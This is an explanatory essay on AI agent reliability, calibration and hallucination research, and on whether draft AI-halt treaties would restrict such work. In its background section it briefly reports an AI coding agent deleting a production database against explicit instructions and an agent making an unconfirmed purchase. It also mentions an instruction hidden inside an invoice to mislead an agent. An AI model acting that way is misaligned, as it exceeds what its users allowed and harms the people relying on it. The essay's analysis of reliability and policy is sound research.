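# Reliability Research on AI Agents and the Definition of Restricted Capability Research

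## Background: agents, reliability and limits on AI research

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little or no human input between steps. If a customer asks about a late parcel, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, sends the refund through the payment system and emails the customer. A language model chooses each step. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, splits up the task, calls the tools, checks results and retries after a failure.

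How much work a firm can hand to an agent depends on the agent's capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and developers measure it by task success. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system does what it is capable of, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took this distinction from aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering. *New Paper*, a plainer account of the same work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, compares the agent with a coworker. A reliable coworker gets the same thing right from one day to the next, copes when conditions are poor, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix.

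An agent that enters supplier invoices for a small firm might get 38 out of every 40 right. It can do the job, but if the two errors could be anywhere and the agent shows the same confidence in every entry, the bookkeeper has to check all 40 and the firm saves almost nothing. If the agent still gets two wrong but flags four entries as doubtful, and the errors are reliably among those four, the bookkeeper only has to check four. The second agent is no more accurate than the first, but the firm can leave it to work and check only the entries it flags.

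Most of the field's terms describe something in that example. An agent hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact, such as an invented order number. The first agent lacked calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Passing the doubtful entries to a person is called abstention. Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change or are hostile, as when a supplier redesigns its invoice or a fraudster hides an instruction inside one.

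Rabanser and colleagues list real failures by AI agents. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The group tested 15 models and found that large gains in accuracy had come with only small gains in reliability, a result they call tentative.

Two summary measures of capability come up repeatedly in the policy debate. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A general capability score combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, which researchers can compare with any other measure.

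### Why a halt would limit research as well as computing power

A halt is an agreed stop to advancing frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day, that allows existing models to stay in use. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people would keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now.

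Proposals to stop or slow frontier AI development multiplied in the second half of 2026. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out a milder aim than a halt, called pacing, which means moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on American and British bills against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. When Nautilus published *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that autumn, neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI by regulation.

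The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². FLOP here means the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, so the limits are on computing power.

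Such a ceiling would not stop capability from rising, because better algorithms raise capability at fixed computing power. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years (10²⁴ divided by 81) and would fall below the monitoring threshold a few months later. A single invention can also save more than the yearly average. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, or roughly two years of progress.

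Monitoring large clusters of chips would also miss much of the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip, can supply. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities.

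The threefold figure may overstate how fast a ceiling would erode. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small training runs and more as the runs grow. By itself, a cap that keeps runs small would therefore reduce the benefit of new algorithms. New algorithms would still erode the cap, and even a plan built on hardware depends on the pace of research. Supporters of a "hardwired pause", described in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, would replace training-capable chips with chips that can only run approved models. They expect the pause to last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training efficiency improves.

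Another approach is to cap what models can do, however they gained the ability. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, with perplexity as one metric (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. However, it tracks pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, named advances outside pretraining among the difficulties with the approach. An agent can become much more dependable through later training or changes to its scaffold while its perplexity stays the same.

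Restricted research is research that an agreement either places under monitoring (controlled) or forbids (prohibited). Scher uses "restricted" only for prohibited research, so drafters comparing documents may find the word used in different senses. He also says that deciding which research to restrict is outside his paper's scope.

### The argument for covering reliability work

Work on reliability tests that boundary. The case for restricting it runs as follows.

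1. Reducing hallucination, improving calibration and securing instruction following is safety work.
2. Unreliability is what holds back unsupervised use of agents.
3. Removing that obstacle has effects that a halt exists to prevent.

The proposed conclusion is that a definition of restricted research should cover such work, its safety label notwithstanding.

Common usage supports the first premise, that reliability research is safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classifies papers using a definition of safety research that includes making models "safer and more reliable". The *Expert Survey* (2025) of reliability and security priorities includes uncertainty quantification, the technical side of calibration, though only four respondents rated it. But safety research may also have effects beyond its purpose. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls the gains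 in general ability that safety work can bring "capabilities externalities". One of its examples is truthfulness, because a model that makes fewer false statements tends to be more accurate. It advises researchers who want a clear safety benefit to work on calibration and honesty instead. So classifying a project as safety research does not settle whether it should be restricted.

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from surveys. An Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, found that unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) reports that Melissa Pan's group surveyed more than 300 teams with agents in production and found that reliability was their top development challenge. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026)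 covers firms that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make certain changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

These figures show that reliability matters to buyers, but they don't fully support the premise. The Anthropic study counts worries about AI in general. The teams in Pan's study had already put their agents into production, so they had learned to manage unreliability. Agents do not get much worse in a month, so the 19-point fall between survey waves reflects shifting trust or a different sample of respondents more than any change in the technology.

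Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) instead argues that the real constraint on firms is risk management, since they must log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor, at a cost that is still too high. If the analysts are right, more dependable agents remove only one of several obstacles, and use will grow less than the premise suggests. Rising accuracy alone might also make agents dependable enough, though Rabanser and colleagues doubt it. They think agents doing autonomous, high-stakes work would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering.

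### Three things the conclusion could mean

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Halt proposals leave existing models in use, so preventing wider use of those models is not in itself the purpose of a halt. The premise needs to specify a more definite effect, and there are three candidates.

Reliability work might raise capability. If the invoice agent's new training also lets it read a layout it previously couldn't, that is a new capability, and similar gains over many tasks would show in a general capability score. Some safety aims may require such gains. *When is AI safety research harmful* cites the case of teaching a system human preferences from examples, which may need a very good model of human psychology. Such projects are clearly relevant to an agreement that restricts capability research, however they are labeled.

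The work might instead raise only economic use. For example, when the agent flags its four doubtful invoices, its success rate stays at 38 in 40, but the firm drops nine tenths of its checking. A deployment-enabling gain is an improvement that makes unsupervised use worthwhile, whether or not the system can do anything new. Capability can also rise without a matching rise in use. In December 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent but a step back on many forms of usefulness, and kept Claude Opus 5.5 for most work, though this is only one user's verdict.

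Some writers define capability to include usefulness. A contributor to the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if capability means anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable, then alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, is a very small subset of capabilities research. This follows from the definition alone, which also covers most product engineering. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats some degree of alignment as a significant constraint on whether AI is useful and commercially viable. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* presents this connection to policymakers and investors as a benefit, arguing that alignment work sharpens a company's competitive edge. That may concern someone drafting a research halt, but an edge in selling today's models is an effect on their use rather than their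 capability.

The remaining possibility is that the work speeds up frontier development. If an AI company builds the flagging method into its coding agents, its engineers may hand over experiments that they used to supervise, and the next model would arrive sooner. Revenue from wider use could also speed up development by paying for more training. Scher and colleagues treat the first danger as central. They want the halt in place before any system can automate AI research, because such a system could find efficient algorithms fast enough to make up for limits on hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a halt, but his outline for legislation addresses the same danger. It includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers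 Warn*.

AI use and frontier development need separate tests, because a policy can change one without changing the other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about rules that delay the release of new models. The public gets the models later, but capabilities keep growing inside the companies, so the article does not count such rules as pacing. Conversely, a reliability method that spreads among bookkeepers but never improves an AI company's own research would increase use without speeding up frontier development.

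### Who decides, and in what order

Three parties face the question at different times. A drafter writes the definition before anyone knows which projects will test it, and a reviewer later applies it to a project. In the MIRI draft, the reviewer would be the Research Controls division of a new technical body. MIRI's *Summary* explains that representatives of each signatory would staff the division, which would also manage and update the restrictions. A research team has to judge its own plans before a reviewer sees them, and a wrong guess could bring penalties, which Scher thinks could plausibly include prison. His informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If a loose definition put calibration research under the same threat, much of that work would probably stop as well, including work no one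 had meant to restrict.

Deciding whether a project is restricted capability research starts with reading the definition and identifying what the method changes in the model or its scaffold. The next steps are to measure the gain and estimate how much agent autonomy it makes worth using, then to trace the effect on frontier development and weigh it against the safety benefit. The last step is to choose a rule and apply it to the project.

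## Reading what the draft definitions restrict

As of December 2026, the available definitions appear to be drafts without legal force. When Scher and colleagues published their agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will to adopt it did not exist. The US and China had made no such agreement by that autumn, and the superintelligence bills Perrigo described were only proposals.

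National law is harder to rule out, because a rule can apply to a machine learning method without mentioning capability research. Scher and colleagues list American laws that a government might use to contain AI research. Export rules require a US organisation to get a licence before sharing a controlled technology with a foreign person. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid an inventor to disclose, publish or even use an invention, and agencies have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents. An agency could presumably do the same to a machine learning patent now, but each order covers a single invention, not a category of research. Scher and colleagues present these laws as possible routes to a restriction, which suggests that the laws do not already amount to one. A team planning a project should still check the rules in its own country.

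Three drafts set out which research on algorithms a halt might cover. The earliest appears in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture. The second, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues then reworked that draft into the MIRI agreement.

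The invoice agent is a convenient test case for each draft definition. Suppose its developer retrains the model to flag the four doubtful entries out of 40. This saves the bookkeeper most of the checking without giving the agent any new ability.

### A definition that no obligation uses

Miotti defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, architectures or techniques that reduces the computing power, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or that improves AI capabilities. If capability means task success, retraining the invoice agent does neither. But Miotti does not define capabilities, and anyone who counts usefulness as a capability would conclude that the retraining improves them.

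That answer doesn't affect the obligations in his treaty, because none of them uses the term. States agree to prohibit AI systems above a computing threshold, and a conference reviews the threshold at least once a year, because dangerous systems will need less computing power as methods improve. Miotti counts new prompting techniques among those improvements. The treaty would allow the retraining project. It would also allow research that plainly raises capability, as long as the resulting systems stayed under the threshold and short of human-level AI, which the treaty bans at any scale.

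Regulators would therefore never have to classify a research project, but they would have to keep lowering the threshold. Each cut would also apply to developers who had no part in the advance that prompted it.

### "Development, deployment, or use"

*Article VIII* of the treaty draft directly restricts five kinds of research, and a project that fits any one of them is covered. The most important for reliability work is improving "the methods used to create frontier models" in ways that would raise model capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use".

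A reviewer first has to decide whether the project improves a method of this kind. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines the methods broadly, from network architecture and training data to training algorithms. The definition includes post-training, the further training that follows pre-training, but excludes methods that leave a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) unchanged, such as prompting. Retraining the invoice agent to flag doubtful entries is therefore covered, but a scaffold that compares each entry with the purchase order and flags mismatches is not, even if it saves the bookkeeper just as much work. Model size makes no difference, so a team could fall under the clause by testing a post-training technique on a small model.

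The reviewer then has to decide whether the improvement raises capabilities or efficiency. The retrained agent is no more capable, but it cuts checking by nine tenths, which in ordinary language makes it more efficient to use. If "efficiency of use" has that ordinary meaning, the treaty draft restricts this reliability gain.

The drafting history supports a narrower reading. Scher and colleagues used the same phrase, "development, deployment, or use", in an earlier version of their report. In their notes, they explain that algorithmic progress currently happens in pre-training, post-training and inference (running a trained model), but that these divisions may blur as AI changes and already fit AlphaGo, the 2016 Go-playing system, poorly. They chose the phrase to cover the same ground without relying on the divisions. If it stands for stages of computation, then efficiency probably means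 computing power per result, and the bookkeeper's time is irrelevant.

A drafter could make that explicit by writing "computational efficiency", but this wording would not exempt every reliability gain. Suppose the firm used to run the agent twice on all 40 invoices and compare the answers. Once the agent flags its doubtful entries, the firm needs to rerun only four invoices, and the total falls from 80 runs to 44. The firm uses 45% less computation even though the agent has no new ability.

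Two of the other descriptions could unintentionally cover reliability work. The first is training methods optimised for consumer hardware, which would restrict a calibration technique designed for a laptop regardless of its effect on capability. The second is research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, which might include research into better systems of hand-written logical rules for checking an agent's steps. The clause on frontier methods doesn't cover such rules because they don't change the model's parameters.

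The article opens by stating its purpose, which is to prevent research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or undermines the treaty's other measures. A team would have a weak defence if it argued that flagging invoices does neither, because the article then designates research that meets *any* of its conditions as restricted.

### "Materially advance toward ASI"

The MIRI agreement is narrower. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" and permits application-specific work, such as work on self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues define ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Retraining an invoice agent is very far from that, and the developer could also call the project application-specific, so the agreement itself would very likely not restrict it.

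A general method for making agents dependable over long tasks is a harder case, because the definition of ASI covers carrying out a plan as well as making one. If errors are independent and uncorrected, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 500-step plan without error less than 1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so about 61% of the time. A reviewer could call that gain material even though the agent can't do any single step that it couldn't do before. The agreement does not define "materially", and its definition of dangerous AI activities includes precursor steps towards superintelligence. The best reply is that a dependable agent of ordinary ability is still not a superintelligence, because consistency does not give it superhuman cognition, but this reply becomes weaker as the underlying models improve.

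In their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues describe a much broader rule than the article itself. They write that their draft restricts research that "advances AI capabilities or performance". The prohibition, they add, would need to cover all research that might make AIs more capable or more efficient to train, including advances in pre-training, post-training and inference algorithms. This differs from the article in ways that affect reliability work:

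- An agent that lets fewer errors through unflagged arguably performs better, even if its success rate is the same.
- "Might" sets a lower bar than "would materially advance".
- Inference includes methods that change no parameters. If an agent reads each invoice five times and keeps the majority answer, the notes could cover the technique, although the agreement's definition of frontier methods, like the treaty draft's, leaves it out.

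The authors make the definitions this broad because they see future innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a major risk to the agreement, partly because such innovations could come with little warning. The flagging project and the majority vote both work at those stages, but neither obviously lets a developer reach a higher capability with less training, which is the danger the authors have in mind. Elsewhere they say the restrictions should be as narrow as possible, but concede that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

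The mismatch between the article and its notes probably comes from revision, as the notes still seem to describe an earlier, broader version of the article. The current notes drop the explanation of "development, deployment, or use" but keep the sentences about performance and inference almost unchanged. Other provisions also became milder. The earlier version proposed monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of certain researchers, while the current one proposes monitoring only their employment status.

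Anyone who cites the MIRI report should therefore give the version and say whether a quotation comes from the article or the notes. The notes are commentary, so they would not bind a signatory. But because "materially" is undefined, a reviewer would probably consult the notes, and could then restrict the invoice project after all.

### Controlled and prohibited research

Under *Article VIII* of the draft treaty, the Research Controls division classifies all restricted research as Controlled or Banned. States must monitor Controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They must prevent Banned research and may not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

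If the division classed the flagging method as Controlled, the team behind the invoice agent could continue under review, and nothing in the article would stop the team from publishing. If the division classed it as Banned, the team could not even teach the method to students. The article gives no criteria for choosing between the classes and no rule for a project that is waiting for a decision.

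Scher catalogues 28 kinds of mechanism for verifying that nobody is doing restricted research, but he defines "restricted" more narrowly than the treaty draft does. A calibration project under monitoring would be restricted under the treaty draft but not under his definition. A drafter who borrows his mechanisms needs to say which definition applies, or inspectors may treat a permitted project as a violation. Scher leaves others to decide which research to restrict, though he gives contributing to AI capabilities as one example of why an agreement might prohibit research.

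Some obligations extend to research outside the boundary. Scher and colleagues propose that each state keep in contact with researchers in areas adjacent to restricted research. States could interview these researchers, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A lab that trains models to be more dependable would be an obvious candidate for these measures. States would also set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. For example, a project that began outside the restriction would have produced a restricted result if the flagging method unexpectedly raised success rates across many unrelated tasks.

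The boundary of restricted research can also change. In the treaty draft, the Research Controls division may clarify or modify the categories, including at the request of a researcher or organisation, so a reliability team could ask for a ruling before starting work. Both MIRI's agreement and the treaty draft let the Director-General, who heads the new international body, change the boundary immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it.

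*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a 15-member council that can approve a change by majority vote. A majority could therefore keep an emergency ban on calibration research in place over the objections of the country where most of the research happens. The council in the MIRI agreement starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. Either government could end such a ban after 30 days, and either could block a permanent exemption for the research.

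### Training limits and the list of approved methods

A project allowed under the research definition may still exceed a limit on the amount of computation in a training run, since these limits apply whatever the run's purpose.

| Provision | Miotti | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
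| Prohibited post-training | No separate limit | Above 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²³ FLOP |
| Oversight begins | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Form of oversight | National regulation and safeguards | Report to the agency; silence for 30 days counts as approval unless the agency extends its review | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| List of approved methods | None | None | Compulsory above 10²² FLOP |

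The same number sets a slightly different limit in Miotti than in the other drafts, because Miotti counts 32-bit operations and the others convert to 16-bit equivalents. A drafter who copies a number therefore also needs to copy its definition.

The post-training limit matters most for reliability work during a halt, because both later drafts count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. A team could use up to 10²² FLOP without approval to train an existing model to flag its doubtful answers. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, take about a week to do that much computation. At the same speed, the cluster would need about 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, where post-training becomes illegal. A run below 10²² FLOP could still violate Article VIII, which restricts research based on its method.

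Training runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agreement's technical body maintains. Inspectors check the training code before a run starts. A team could use a listed technique to make a model better calibrated without anyone having to decide whether calibration is a capability. A new technique for the same purpose would first have to be added to the list, even if it did nothing for capability, and the agreement gives no criteria for adding techniques.

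Scher and colleagues would also use the list for detection, treating novel methods in a monitored run as evidence that restricted research had taken place. This inference is weak for reliability work, where a method can be new without making a model more capable. Someone might devise a new way to reward a model for admitting doubt without bringing the model any closer to superintelligence, and would then have to explain to inspectors where the method came from.

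A safety purpose would not excuse a training run over the limit. Both drafts presume that AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation aims at superintelligence. A team would need to get authorisation first, and both drafts allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The treaty draft requires a two-thirds vote of its council for an exception, while the MIRI agreement leaves the decision to its technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Testing how often an agent fails fits the phrase "safety evaluations" fairly well, but training it to fail less often does not, so a team would have to persuade the Director-General that the training belongs among the "other activities deemed safe".

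## Identifying what methods against hallucination and miscalibration change

Before judging whether a reliability project is restricted, a reviewer has to work out what its method does. Four questions apply to any method:

1. Does it change the model's weights, which the drafts call parameters?
2. Does it raise peak task success, the share of tasks the model gets right when it attempts all of them?
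3. Does it carry over to training new models?
4. How much computing does it need?

The treaty draft's clause on frontier methods covers only methods that change weights, and both later drafts cap the computation used in a training run. The answers to the other two questions show whether the project gives a developer a more capable model, now or in the next generation.

### Where hallucinations come from

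Much recent work builds on an explanation by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can label as valid whatever scores above a threshold. A model that sorts badly gives some errors as much probability as it gives valid statements, so it will sometimes write them. The result is a lower bound on how often a pretrained model generates errors:

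generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers to a question. A birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday claims should therefore give a wrong birthday at least about 19% of the time.

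Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when no pattern separates them. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Other errors don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a related cause, in which a model can have the relevant facts and still follow a more familiar association to the wrong answer.

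Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no further training after pretraining. For example, a system that combines a database of answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. A developer can therefore reduce false statements without adding new abilities by having the model answer less often when it is likely to be wrong. The developer can also make the model right more often, but that usually requires new abilities.

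A drafter who defines hallucination should tie it to the facts rather than the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the source text. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct new theorem.

### How grading rewards guessing

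Post-training is partly meant to remove false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after it because of how benchmarks are graded. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while a model that abstains has none. Guessing always has the higher expected score under this grading, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up with models that guess.

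The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Suppose the model's chance of being right is p. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model does best by answering exactly when it is more confident than the target. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 points for 75%, but a 2-point penalty matches a target of 67%.)

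The rule reverses the ranking of the two invoice agents, each of which would get 38 of 40 invoices right if it entered them all. Under accuracy-only grading, the agent that never flags scores 38, and the agent that passes its four doubtful entries to the bookkeeper scores 36. With a 90% target, the first agent loses 18 points for its two errors and scores 20, while the second still scores 36.

Changing how a benchmark is scored affects only future models, by changing what developers aim for in training. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

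### Fewer errors without more knowledge

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published with the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated from the first three.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
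| Share right among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Score with a 50% confidence target | −4 | −51 |

The newer model made 49 fewer errors and gave two fewer right answers than the older model, o4-mini. Almost all of the improvement came from declining questions that o4-mini got wrong, with no sign that the newer model could answer more questions correctly. An accuracy leaderboard would still rank o4-mini higher. The comparison does not show the effect of any single method, since the models may differ in much more than their willingness to abstain. The newer model still guesses too often for a 50% confidence target, under which it would have scored higher by declining every question.

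Model size does not seem to determine how well a model abstains. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were each given 200 invented species names and could answer "NA". Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The small gpt-5-nano did best and the larger gpt-5 got 97.5% right, but the worst performer, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, was also small. The task is easy in one respect, because a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score.

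Developers can also train a model to abstain, usually with reinforcement learning. They give some reward for answering "I don't know", and training adjusts the model's weights to increase its total reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

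A fixed reward also sets one confidence threshold for every task. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model should answer whenever it is more than 30% sure, whether the user is doing a quiz or paying an invoice. Training with varying confidence targets is meant to solve this, but it has proved difficult. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, put a random target in each training prompt and applied the t/(1 − t) penalty to a model with 4 billion parameters. The model barely responded to the target. It declined too often even at a target of zero, where it should have attempted everything, and it was often less accurate than with ordinary training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes RLEC, a method for training models to follow the stated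 target directly.

A project that claims better abstention should explain how it counts abstentions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge and separates answers that call a question unanswerable from other refusals. Without that distinction, a model that wrongly calls questions unanswerable could look cautious.

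### Measuring calibration

Abstention works only if the model's confidence tracks its chance of being right. The two standard measures of calibration are expected calibration error and the Brier score. To compute expected calibration error, researchers sort answers by stated confidence into bins, often ten, and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

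In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. It reports how many cases it answered and how many of those it got wrong.

Consider three versions of the invoice agent, each of which gets 38 of 40 entries right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Entries made at a 90% threshold | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
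| 100% on every entry | 0.05 | 0.050 | 40 | 2 |
| 95% on every entry | 0 | 0.048 | 40 | 2 |
| 100% on 36 entries, 50% on the four doubtful ones | 0 | 0.025 | 36 | 0 |

An agent that states 95% confidence every time has zero calibration error, yet the bookkeeper still has to check all 40 entries. Only the agent in the last row saves work, because it separates the doubtful entries from the rest. Its Brier score reflects this difference. If a project reports only calibration error, its model may have learned its average success rate without learning which answers to doubt.

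### Training a model to report honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence with each answer and rewarded it as follows:

reward = a − (q − a)²

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

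Wu and colleagues derived the same formula from the confidence-target rule by rescaling its rewards to stay within fixed limits, then averaging them over all targets between 0 and 1. A model trained this way states one confidence, and the user can set any threshold afterwards. This method worked, whereas training on random targets had failed.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared their method, RLCR, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and with two confidence estimators added to the ordinary model.

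| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary, plus a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

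The ordinary model's calibration error, 0.37, equals its error rate, as would happen if it claimed near-total confidence in every answer. Rewarding honesty removed almost all of the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the six other datasets, the model rewarded for honesty was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model (56.2% against 53.9%), but its calibration error of 0.21 was still large.

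The Brier scores are less impressive. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always said "62%" would have a Brier score of about 0.235, while RLCR reached 0.21. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the overall success rate, and a smaller part from telling good answers from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues report stronger sorting on a different task. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and measured how much abstaining raised a model's ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, compared with answering everything. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, the logarithm of the gain was 0.806, against 0.207 for GPT-5. If this is the natural logarithm, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. Each model is compared with itself, so the larger gain does not mean that the small model was better at mathematics.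 On SimpleQA, which it had not trained on, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers.

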